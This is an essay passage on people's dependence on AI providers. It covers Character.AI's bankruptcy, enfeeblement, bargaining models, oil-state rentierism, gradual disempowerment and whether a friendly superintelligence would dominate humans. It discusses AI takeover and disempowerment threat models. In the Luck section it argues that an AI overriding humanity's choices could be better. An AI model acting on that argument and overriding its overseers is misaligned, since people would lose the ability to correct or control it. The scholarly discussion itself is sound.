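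Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, the mistakes they still make may therefore be the ones another model is least likely to catch. A doctor who makes more mistakes than the AI can still be a useful check on it if her mistakes are different.

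### When the provider goes bankrupt

Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters that may act as friends, therapists or romantic partners, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) reported that the company had warned the platform would shut down completely if nobody bought it.

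Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won its bankruptcy auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other payment (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part is $24.7 million and a court hearing is still to come, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If the sale goes through, the service will keep running.

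Character.AI's users had very little say in the sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret until the judge made it name an investment firm, Octave Advisors. The attorneys general of 42 states objected to the sale because the data include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. The company says that under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer, so minors will lose theirs even if the service survives.

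Another company's chatbot is a poor replacement for a Character.AI character that someone has confided in for a year, even though nobody needs Character.AI the way they need food. Some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study kept "memory files" to preserve an AI partner from one session to the next. They had seen that they might lose the partner and built their own fallback, though it would work only if another provider could run the partner from those files.

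### The Machine Stops

E. M. Forster imagined the extreme case in his 1909 short story "The Machine Stops". People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music, medicine and conversation. Every worker knows one small part of the Machine and nobody understands the whole, so it runs with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". When the music goes wrong and the bathwater begins to smell, people complain, then get used to it. Eventually the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself, and when the Machine stops, the people inside it die.

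The Machine means no harm to the people inside it, but they die because there is only one Machine and none of them can repair it or live without it. Real AI would probably be harder to lose all at once, since people can store copies of a model in many places and run them on different computers. A capable AI could also teach people how to maintain it, if they wanted to learn.

Russell discusses Forster's story in *Human Compatible* (2019) and explains why he expects enfeeblement. Until now, each generation has had to teach the next how to run civilization, because there was no other way to keep it going. Machines that could run it would remove the incentive to teach. In 2022 the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika included enfeeblement in a list of hazards from AI and compared it to the situation in the film *WALL-E*, where robots look after passive humans on a spaceship.

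Both warnings predate nearly all the experiments described here, and those experiments are far too short to confirm them. But there are small signs of the process Russell described. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers, most of whom said that learning with AI tends to be shallower. One said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced" as people who grew up without it. In 12 of the 13 accounts, the juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement things, because the AI already told them. They still asked about business rules and overall system design, so the seniors were still teaching them.

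### Electricity and trade

One could reply that people already depend on systems they could not replace, and are much better off for it. Hardly anyone in a modern city could grow enough food or get through a winter without outside supplies. Yet trade has made people safer as well as richer, because a region that can import grain need not starve when its harvest fails. Electricity keeps hospitals running and vaccines cold. By this argument, AI would be another such system.

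The reply is right that dependence can be worth accepting. Let g be the benefit of a supply in a year when it works, q the chance that it fails in a given year, and L how much worse off people are in a failure than if they had never had the supply. The supply is worth having if

(1 − q)g > qL

If g is 10, q is 1% and L is 100, the expected benefit is 9.9 and the expected loss is 1. The loss from a power cut stays fairly small because crews usually restore the power within hours or days. If nobody knew how to restart the grid, L might be 2,000 instead, and the expected loss would be 20. That would exceed the expected benefit even though the supply failed no more often than before.

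AI could raise L in this way because it can take over the repairs as well as the service. Electric lighting replaced lamplighters but still needed electricians, whose knowledge makes it safe for everyone else not to know how the system works. An AI that ran the grid, diagnosed its faults and trained its engineers would leave far fewer people able to take over. The same AI might also have replaced the people who knew how to run the hospitals and the water supply, so a single failure could require many lost skills at once. An AI's failures can also be harder to notice than a power cut, because its wrong answers can look like right ones.

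None of this has to happen. A country could use AI to run its grid and still pay engineers to practise running it, provided it did not keep putting off the expense. But even with that practice, people would lack a protection that trade usually provides if the AI needed nothing from them. A country that stops selling grain loses its customers' money, whereas such an AI would lose nothing by stopping its work.

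## Bargaining power when the provider no longer needs the people it supports

When people rely on a provider that does not need them, how much this weakens them depends on what each side would have without a deal.

### What each side gets without a deal

Suppose a provider and the people it supplies can make 100 units of goods a year by working together. Without a deal, the provider would make 40 and the people would make 20. Neither side will accept less than it could make alone, which leaves 40 units for them to divide.

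In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases. Let Y be what the two sides make together, V what the provider makes alone, and P what the people make alone. Nash's rule gives the people the amount x that makes

(x − P)(Y − x − V)

as large as possible. This multiplies the people's gain from the deal by the provider's gain. The two gains always add up to Y − P − V, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So each side gets what it could make alone plus half of the rest, and the people receive

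x = P + (Y − P − V)/2

which here is 20 + 20 = 40. The table shows what happens if people lose skills or the provider needs them less. Joint output is 100 throughout.

| Invented example | Provider alone | People alone | Left to divide | People receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side needs the other | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| People lose most of their skills | 40 | 5 | 55 | 32.5 |
| Provider automates much of the work | 75 | 20 | 5 | 22.5 |
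| People lose skills and provider automates nearly everything | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In the last case, people can claim only 5, and anything above that is a gift. The provider may give them 60, more than they ever got by bargaining. But if they ask for 70, or for a say in what the provider makes, they have nothing to withhold if it refuses.

The equal split is a simplification, since a patient or well-organised side may get more than half. That doesn't affect the last row, where there is nothing to split. The figure of 5 depends on people keeping their land and tools when talks fail, but Mohseni's model allows for conflict that would leave them with less.

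Fallback capacity also becomes more valuable as the provider becomes self-sufficient. When the provider can make 40 units alone, each extra unit that people can make for themselves raises what they receive by half a unit. When it can make 95 alone, each extra unit raises what they receive by a full unit, because they can claim only what they make themselves.

### Why governments and companies have needed people

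Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions have needed people's taxes and consent as well as their work. States that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and has to worry about a revolt. Companies need staff and customers, and most customers get their money from wages.

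People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this influence too. A strike achieves little against an employer that can run its business with AI, and a boycott achieves little against a company that sells mostly to other companies. People may begin to lose bargaining power before AI can do their jobs, because families and firms will stop paying for training in work they expect machines to take over.

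Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. Economists speak of a "resource curse" when a country rich in natural resources ends up poorer or worse governed than others. Drago and Laine use "intelligence curse" to mean that governments and companies that can rely on AI will lose their incentive to invest in people. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money or could threaten their hold on power. Silicon Valley firms, for example, gave engineers free meals and laundry because good engineers were hard to find. If AI can do the engineering, the firms have no reason to provide these benefits, and the state has less reason to pay for engineering schools.

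Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies provided a similar share, governments would depend much less on what their citizens earn.

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2025) argues in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* that a basic income, which many people propose as the remedy for lost wages, is insecure because a government short of money can "just cut off the spigot". In her view, people with a skill others pay for are more secure because someone depends on them. She prefers higher minimum wages and better working conditions. These would help while employers still want workers, but a higher minimum wage also makes AI cheaper by comparison.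 Even if these measures fail, her objection to basic income still holds.

### Growing richer while losing influence

Losing bargaining power doesn't necessarily make people poorer. Suppose AI makes the economy almost ten times as large, so that the provider alone produces 950 units while people alone still produce 5. If the provider gives them another 95, they have 100, two and a half times the 40 they used to get by bargaining. But their share of total output has fallen from 40% to about 10%, and they would lose 95 of their 100 units if the provider stopped giving.

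In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people might live well on investments, public payments or a basic income while AI systems made more and more of the decisions about what to build and buy. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law was. Crime might fall and public services improve, so few people would have an obvious reason to complain.

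They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach a wider audience. Indigenous cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but they have relatively little influence within the states around them.

People might not stay comfortable either. Food and housing could become unaffordable, even in a very rich economy, if AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call this "absolute disempowerment". A government could prevent it by taxing AI and sharing out the money, but citizens would then depend on the government for income while it no longer depended on them for revenue, which would give it leverage over them.

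### States that live on oil

Oil states are a better test of this than the cash-transfer trials, because a government that sells oil can pay its bills without taxing anyone's work. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Hossein Mahdavy made this point about Iran in 1970. He used the term "rentier states" for governments that receive large payments from abroad, and observed that they can buy off some opponents and coerce others. Later scholars summarized the idea as "no representation without taxation".

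Researchers disagree about whether oil keeps authoritarian governments in power. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time, using records going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Many of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The rate was five times as high when Andersen and Ross defined oil producers as countries that produced at least $500 worth of oil per person a year, instead of $100.

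Part of the disagreement is about what to compare oil states with. Haber and Menaldo compared them with their own pasts, and many had become somewhat more democratic. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil had moved much further toward democracy over the same period. Similarly, the chickadee experiment needed a comparison group of birds that had never had a feeder.

The timing also fits the theory. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross think this is why oil began to hold back democracy, though they say they cannot prove it. They estimate that oil income explains only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers.

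Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. But Smith and Waldner find that any political curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the small Gulf states distort the statistics. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while producing a lot of oil, and oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. It seems that oil revenue can help rulers ignore their citizens' demands for a say, but often doesn't.

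### Why some oil states are generous

A government can deny people a say and still provide for them. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, have had long-lasting autocrats, and received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people still live in abject poverty.

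Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers spend on the public when an organised mass movement threatens to overthrow them, as one did in Oman. When they tested this on other countries, they found that secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years in oil states that faced such a threat than in oil states that did not. Threats from separatists, who want to leave the country instead of taking it over, had no such effect.

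Omanis had little leverage as workers or taxpayers, but they could rebel, and the government provided schools and clinics partly for that reason, not purely out of generosity. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect a rebellion early and put it down with drones. They also fear that rulers who gave way under such pressure could later return to repression. Eibl and Hertog offer some reassurance on that point, because welfare programmes tend to last once they exist, and cutting them gives opponents a cause to unite around.

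AI might weaken people's bargaining power more than oil does. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. A government with capable AI might need neither the people nor the other industries.

### The rations of 1876

A provider can also use its supply to take something from the people who rely on it. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States recognised a large reservation for the Lakota and other Sioux peoples that included the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota. It also promised four years of daily rations to those who settled there. Congress kept paying for the food after the four years ended. As the bison herds shrank, many Lakota came to rely on government beef and flour.

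In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills. The government tried to buy the land the next year, but the Lakota refused. War followed, and in June 1876 Lakota and Cheyenne fighters defeated the army at the Little Bighorn. That August, Congress voted to stop paying for the Sioux's food until they gave up the Black Hills. Commissioners then brought the chiefs an agreement that was already written. Under the 1868 treaty, giving up any of the reservation required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men. Only about a tenth signed, and Congress took the land anyway in 1877.

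The Lakota could refuse to sell the hills in 1875 because they could live without the government's money. By threatening their rations, Congress reduced what they would have without a deal, which is P in Nash's terms.

The Lakota case shows how quickly a supply can turn into leverage. Eight years after the treaty, different politicians controlled the same food, and they were angry about a defeat and under pressure from gold miners. The case is not an example of benevolent provisioning gone wrong, because the government had wanted land and peace from the start. Nor did the rations alone make the Lakota dependent, since the loss of the bison and the war would have left many of them hungry anyway.

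An AI might not want anything people have. It would then have no reason to threaten them, and the danger would be neglect. Human owners of AI are more likely to want something from people, such as land, votes or the repeal of a law that limits the owners.

### Votes, property and law

People have power that does not come from their work. Someone who has never had a job can vote, own a house and sue the government. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its citizens became much richer without losing their say in government. Drago and Laine accept this example, and they cite research finding that countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the usual political harm when they discovered oil. Andersen and Ross note that oil seems to keep autocracies in place but has no effect on democracies on average. This is good evidence that established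 rights can survive when a government no longer depends mainly on taxes from its citizens' work.

However, Norway still needed Norwegians to do nearly everything else. Kulveit and colleagues point out that laws work through the people who apply them, and that officials and soldiers can refuse an order. AI systems that obeyed whoever controlled them would remove that protection, even if the constitution stayed the same. Property depends on enforcement too. The Lakota had a treaty, but the Supreme Court didn't uphold an award for the Black Hills until 1980. They have refused the money, which came to more than $100 million with interest, because they want the land.

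Rights of this kind are therefore most useful while governments still need people to enforce them. *Position* responds to the same worry by urging governments to tax AI use now, before they lose their reason to do so.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger case for property. Even if no human earned a wage, the people who owned AI would receive the income from it. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest. The essay therefore expects power to concentrate among a few owners and officials, and doubts that they would lose control of AI that did what they wanted. The essay's guess is that the disempowerment of all humans under such conditions is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

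This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it is less comforting for anyone who owns little. A person who lives on payments from a handful of AI owners has no more bargaining power than one who lives on payments from an AI. Even someone with savings would be more exposed than today, because if her labour had no value, she could not earn back what she lost. Measures of human influence can hide this difference. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their measure, H, shows how much influence people have but not how it is shared among them.

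### People who are cared for anyway

Children and pensioners receive food, housing and medical care without doing paid work, and many live well. If they can live well without bargaining power, perhaps everyone can.

But children and pensioners have other people to protect them. A child has parents who earn money and vote, and a government that neglects its schools will later have fewer skilled workers to tax. Pensioners vote in large numbers, many have children who would object if their pensions stopped, and today's workers want the system to be there when they retire. If nobody's work were needed, there would be no working generation to defend the rest. People who still had power, such as the owners of AI companies, might go on caring for their own relatives, but most people are not related to them.

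A provider that cares about people may also support them without bargaining. As long as it does, people without bargaining power can live just as comfortably, though they may still object to living by someone else's permission. The support will continue only if the care lasts through changes of leadership and the provider can afford it. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income might fall behind competitors that did not. Its government could want to keep paying and still decide that it had to cut the payments, and its citizens would have no leverage to stop it.

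### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like the one by Kulveit and colleagues leave out how societies respond to change. These accounts describe feedback that makes each problem worse, but hardly any that slows it down. He finds it implausible that people would watch their influence disappear without organising against it. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

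In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the idea to a general audience. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI, while a sudden seizure of power might not. It concludes that much of the work can wait until the problem starts to appear.

The problem with that advice is that people's ability to respond depends heavily on the leverage they are losing. Workers can strike effectively as long as companies need them, and a government has to listen to protesters as long as it relies on human police. By the time the loss is obvious, strikes and protests may be much weaker. Companies that profit from replacing people will also have more money to spend on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which used its profits for decades to influence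 governments and public attitudes.

Resistance may still change the outcome, and Jedlička is right that forecasts should include it. He predicts that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives. If so, people might keep more influence than Kulveit and colleagues fear, but suffer serious harm in the conflict.

### Labour's share of income

If people are losing economic leverage, the loss might show up in the share of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues say that this share has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. But a narrower measure, employee pay and benefits, has fallen from a peak of around 58% of US gross domestic income in about 1970 to about half now.

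The 60% figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their labour, while the 50% figure counts only employees, so the gap between them does not measure a fall in labour's share. The decline in the employee share began decades before AI could do office work. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the market power of large companies, among other causes. Profits also rise and fall with the business cycle, so figures for a few quarters could not show how much of any recent drop was due to AI, or whether it would continue.

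A smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. If national income doubles while labour's share falls from 50% to 40%, total pay still rises by 60%. That is consistent with relative disempowerment, but also with an ordinary boom in which profits grow faster than wages. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes.

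Even those figures would not fully measure bargaining power, which depends on what an employer would lose if people stopped working. Nurses might receive a smaller share of a hospital's income after AI took over its paperwork and still be able to close the wards by walking out.

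## Whether people are free under a kind and powerful provider

People with no bargaining power might still live well if their provider is kind enough, but whether they would be free is a separate question. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald dotes on his wife Nora and lets her do much as she likes, but nineteenth-century law and custom allow him to stop her whenever he chooses. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, Nora is free as long as Torvald stays indulgent. Republican political theorists, who draw on the ideas of the Roman republic, say she is never free, because she needs his permission even when he gives it.

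### What domination means

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to revive this view. In 1997 he wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts it as interference to remove an option, attach a penalty to it, deceive someone about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. The choices that matter most are the "basic liberties", such as speaking, moving house, managing one's own affairs and deciding whom to associate with.

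"Arbitrary" here means unchecked, not cruel or random. The person subject to the power has no reliable control over how it is used. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of someone who wants to drink less. He hands a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When she withholds the key for a day, she interferes, but on his terms. If she waits the 24 hours because she thinks it is good for him, and would keep the key for a month if she thought that better, she dominates him, even though she has done the same thing.

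No citizen can control a government alone in this way. Pettit argues that citizens can do it together if they can vote officials out, challenge them in court and protest, and if the law makes officials treat like cases alike. He proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether this works. Someone who learns that the state will build a prison near her home should have good reason to think she was merely unlucky, and that the decision did not depend on officials' hostility or indifference to her.

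Pettit's test for freedom between individuals is the "eyeball test". People pass it if they can look each other in the eye without having good reason for the fear or deference that another's power to interfere might inspire. The test concerns reasons more than feelings, so a defiant slave fails it even if he fears nobody, and being shy with everyone doesn't make a free citizen fail.

### From Minsky's pets to Sparrow's masters

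In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later welcomed the idea, saying people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even this lucky outcome would be a kind of slavery. He was responding to researchers who hope to make superintelligent AI safe by making it friendly.

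Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument as a series of premises. Slightly rearranged, it goes like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are not free while something dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, even if it never does interfere.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
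5. So it would dominate them, and they should not want it to exist.

Luck uses an analogy to explain why the conclusion matters. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they will most likely arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Similarly, if friendly AI is the best case and is still bad, nobody needs to work out how likely AI is to be friendly. But someone fleeing a war might board even that plane, and Sparrow allows that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

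The third premise is Pettit's theory, which many philosophers reject. The fourth holds only if the AI is too capable for people to resist, so it does not cover an assistant that its user can cancel. But *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that weaker systems, such as advertising and social media algorithms, already threaten republican liberty, because they can influence people's thoughts without their noticing and people have little power over them. The dominating party is presumably the company running the algorithms, since Pettit holds that only an agent aware of its power can dominate anyone.

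### Three replies that Sparrow considers

One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was in people's interests. Sparrow answers that a dictator who does the same is still a dictator. Pettit's theory supports him, because the AI would act on its own view of what was good for people, and nothing would force it to respect theirs. For example, an AI that locked away all the wine might lengthen many lives, but the drinkers would have had no say. The reply shows that people could be treated well, which is enough for anyone who cares only about treatment, but it does not show that they would be free.

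Sparrow takes more seriously the idea that an AI might only carry out what people had decided. He objects that people under a power are free only if they can take that power away. Citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence, which would obey them only as long as it wanted to.

This objection is right about an AI that nobody can stop. But whether people could stop an obedient AI is a question about engineering and politics, and Sparrow takes his answer from other writers' assumptions about superintelligence. If people really could overrule the AI or shut it down, they would have the kind of control that Pettit requires. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's test to superintelligence and concludes that a formal power to override it is worthless without the practical ability to use it. It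 also notes that Pettit's theory was not designed to explain how people could contest the decisions of something far more capable than they are. A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another one, but people who doubted a superintelligence's plan for the economy might have only the superintelligence to ask.

An obedient AI must also obey someone in particular. If it did whatever the majority wanted, the minority might have no protection, and if it obeyed one company, that company would dominate everyone else.

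The remaining reply is that engineers could build the AI so that it never wanted to harm people. Sparrow thinks an AI that never *will* want to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He accepts that an AI that *cannot* want to harm them would leave them free, but he doubts that anyone could build one. He also fears that its fixed idea of people's interests might be mistaken, and questions whether something so limited would be an agent at all.

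The doubt about agency is weak. Luck points out that most people are incapable of really wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. Simpson reports that Pettit generally demands external checks on the powerful, but accepts an internal one if it makes them unable to act, as a phobia would. This reply therefore succeeds in principle, even on republican terms.

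But the limit would have to be stricter than the reply suggests. An AI could ban smoking or choose people's spouses without wanting to harm anyone. People would be free only if the AI could not override their basic liberties, including the liberty to make bad choices. Anyone who could rewrite the limit would also have power over everyone it protected.

This arrangement might also be bad for the AI. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that if AIs come to matter morally and to have desires, shaping those desires to make them willing servants would impair their autonomy. He treats this as a reason not to create such AIs, but one that other reasons could outweigh.

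### Luck's reply: God and the best amount of freedom

Luck responds to Sparrow by replacing the superintelligence in the argument with God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow's argument is sound, people should apparently hope that God does not exist. Luck goes through Sparrow's reasons and finds none that applies to a friendly AI but not to a perfectly good God.

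Someone who would dislike living under God can accept this result. In Luck's other argument, which does not depend on religion, a decadent future humanity decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. If the AI cannot act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life, but if the AI can, it stops the attack. The second future is better even though the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that the first premise is wrong as it stands, and that people should want "optimal" freedom, which means as much freedom as they can have while something stands ready to stop them when stopping them is right.

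Luck takes a more ordinary example from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some unchecked power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of good care and intimacy. But children eventually outgrow this power, and an adult under a superintelligence never would. Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

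Luck's examples show that freedom can be worth giving up to prevent something terrible. Most of Sparrow's argument still holds, because the people in the second future remain unfree. The examples also don't rule out that a court or an international body, which people could contest, might have stopped the attack instead.

### If interference is very unlikely

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the third premise. As Moen summarises their view, you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you, and another person's mere power to prevent you does not make you unfree. Goldwater notes that they accept the awkward consequence that how unfree a kind master's slave is depends on how likely the master is to interfere. By this standard, an AI that was almost certain never to interfere would leave people almost entirely free.

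Pettit replies that the slave has two separate things to worry about: the chance that the master will interfere and the master's power over him. Kindness reduces the chance of interference but not the power. Pettit also argues that nobody can become free by winning a powerful person's favor. If freedom depended only on the probability of interference, a slave could gain some freedom by flattering his master.

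Carter and Kramer's side has a reasonable answer to the point about flattery. A slave who has to flatter his master to keep his day off has lost an option, because he cannot both speak his mind and have the day off. Goldwater similarly argues that the supposed examples of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. Flattery is also a less natural worry with an AI, since people would have no reason to grovel if it were kind to everyone regardless of how they behaved towards it.

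The two theories may disagree less about a permanent superintelligence than about a mortal slaveholder. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a constant 0.1% chance each year of turning against people. The chance that it does so is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, so even someone who cares only about probable interference has good reason to object to a power that nobody can ever remove. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, suggests that the two theories might reach the same verdicts because power and interference tend to go together. A truly reliable AI would have power over people without interfering with them, so the choice between the theories would matter a great deal.

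### If any group could be a master

Simpson objects that republican freedom is impossible for anyone, with or without AI. Pettit relies on citizens to restrain the state by standing ready to resist it together. But citizens who can act together to resist a state can also do so to attack one of their neighbours.

Simpson asks readers to imagine a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, drawing water from a village well that higher castes also use. In the past the villagers might have killed him for it. Now they have all sincerely rejected caste, and he draws water without worrying. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit says goodwill is not enough to make anyone free. By that standard the villagers still dominate him, and every group strong enough to attack someone dominates that person. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on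 other people's virtue.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a group has the power to attack only if its members know of each other's wishes and have a plan they can all follow. Two strangers who would each like to mug a jogger do not dominate her if neither knows the other exists. The white customers of a café in the segregated American South dominated a Black man who walked in, because each knew that the others would help throw him out. Pettit adds that drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this does not enable them to attack cyclists together, because they have no shared plan for doing so.

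This works well for strangers and for a whole nation. It is less convincing in a village, where people all know each other and could agree on a plan in minutes. Lovett and Pettit grant that a person might reasonably fear such a group, but they call this a fear that domination will arise. For the man at the well, there seems to be little difference between living with that fear and already being dominated.

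Their reply gives no reason to think that a superintelligence wouldn't dominate people, because a single AI needs no allies, and many copies of one model, if they could communicate, might agree on a plan almost instantly. But Simpson's conclusion gives some support to those who would trust a friendly AI. If everyone already depends on their neighbours' decency, depending on an AI's decency is not a wholly new kind of risk. The difference in degree is still large, because villagers can restrain one another and call the police, while nobody could restrain the superintelligence that Sparrow describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists generally treat domination as a matter of degree.

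### Domination or inferiority?

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls worries about domination "an unstable amalgam" of two concerns, protection from invasion and objections to social hierarchy. A 2024 review of his book *The Pecking Order* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains the second concern as a claim against being subordinate to others in power, authority or regard.

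Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors or inferiors. He has human institutions in mind, but if the rule applies to AI, no machine could be people's superior, however powerful it was. People could still object that the machine might invade their lives, and they could object to its human owners, who could be their superiors. An AI provider that ruled everyone equally might then be less objectionable than a company whose directors ruled everyone else.

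Pettit thinks Kolodny's view gives the wrong answer about Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, he argues, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards her, without any change to the law that gives him power over her. Pettit seems right about this, because Nora would still have reason to want the law changed.

But Kolodny may have identified why Minsky's remark bothers people. The word "pet" suggests low rank as well as a lack of control. Kolodny's rule was meant to exclude bodies such as states, which are hard to see as anyone's social superior. The case for excluding an AI that talks to people, judges them and makes plans for them is less obvious.

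### Dependence and domination can come apart

Pettit distinguishes being free of other people's wills from being self-sufficient. Someone who cannot grow her own food is not unfree just because she has to buy it. Dependence here means being worse off when a supply stops than if it had never started. Dependence and domination can each occur without the other.

| Case | Are the recipients dependent? | Does the provider dominate them? |
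|---|---|---|
| A kind slaveholder feeds a slave who could still farm for himself | No | Yes |
| A trustee manages the money of a client who can dismiss him | Yes, if she has forgotten how to do it | No, while she can tell when to dismiss him |
| A remote town has only one employer | Yes, if workers gave up other livelihoods | Yes, unless something restrains it |
| Someone fills a bird feeder in a wood full of seed | No | Not by controlling the feeder |

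The trustee can refuse to release money for an expensive holiday, but the client set the terms and can replace him. Even if she cannot manage without a trustee after twenty years, she is still free in Pettit's sense. But if she can no longer read the accounts, she may not notice him misusing her money, and her right to dismiss him will do little to protect her. In the same way, people who depend on an AI could come to be dominated by it if they lost the ability to check its work.

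In the town, the employer could sack a worker for what he says about the government. In a similar example from Pettit, the employer chooses to let workers speak as they wish at election time, so they have some latitude, but only with the employer's permission. The workers could have plenty of collective bargaining power, because the employer may need them badly, and each of them would still have to watch what he says. A rule against political dismissals would remove much of the domination but leave the town just as dependent on its one employer.

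An income from elsewhere would also help. Pettit wants the state to support people who cannot earn a living, including those whose skills a new technology has made redundant, partly to stop others from exploiting their need by imposing contracts that would put them under someone's power. Republicans can therefore favour generous provisioning, as long as the provider cannot use it at will.

Ending a gift may not count as interference. Kolodny says that a driver who refuses a hitchhiker a lift does not seem to interfere with the hitchhiker's choice, and a householder who stops buying seed for the bird feeder seems much the same. A provider that tells people to stop criticising it or lose their income is different, because it attaches a penalty to speaking. The threat has little force against people who can easily get an income elsewhere, just as taking down the feeder has little effect on birds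 surrounded by seed.

The householder could also trap the birds, whether or not she had ever fed them. Likewise, Sparrow's superintelligence would dominate people just as completely if it gave them nothing and left them to grow their own food, so refusing its gifts would not make them free. By contrast, a company that was the only seller of food but could not force anyone to do anything would get all its power over people from controlling the food supply. A second seller could take much of that power away.

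## Whether a benevolent AI would see the harm and avoid it

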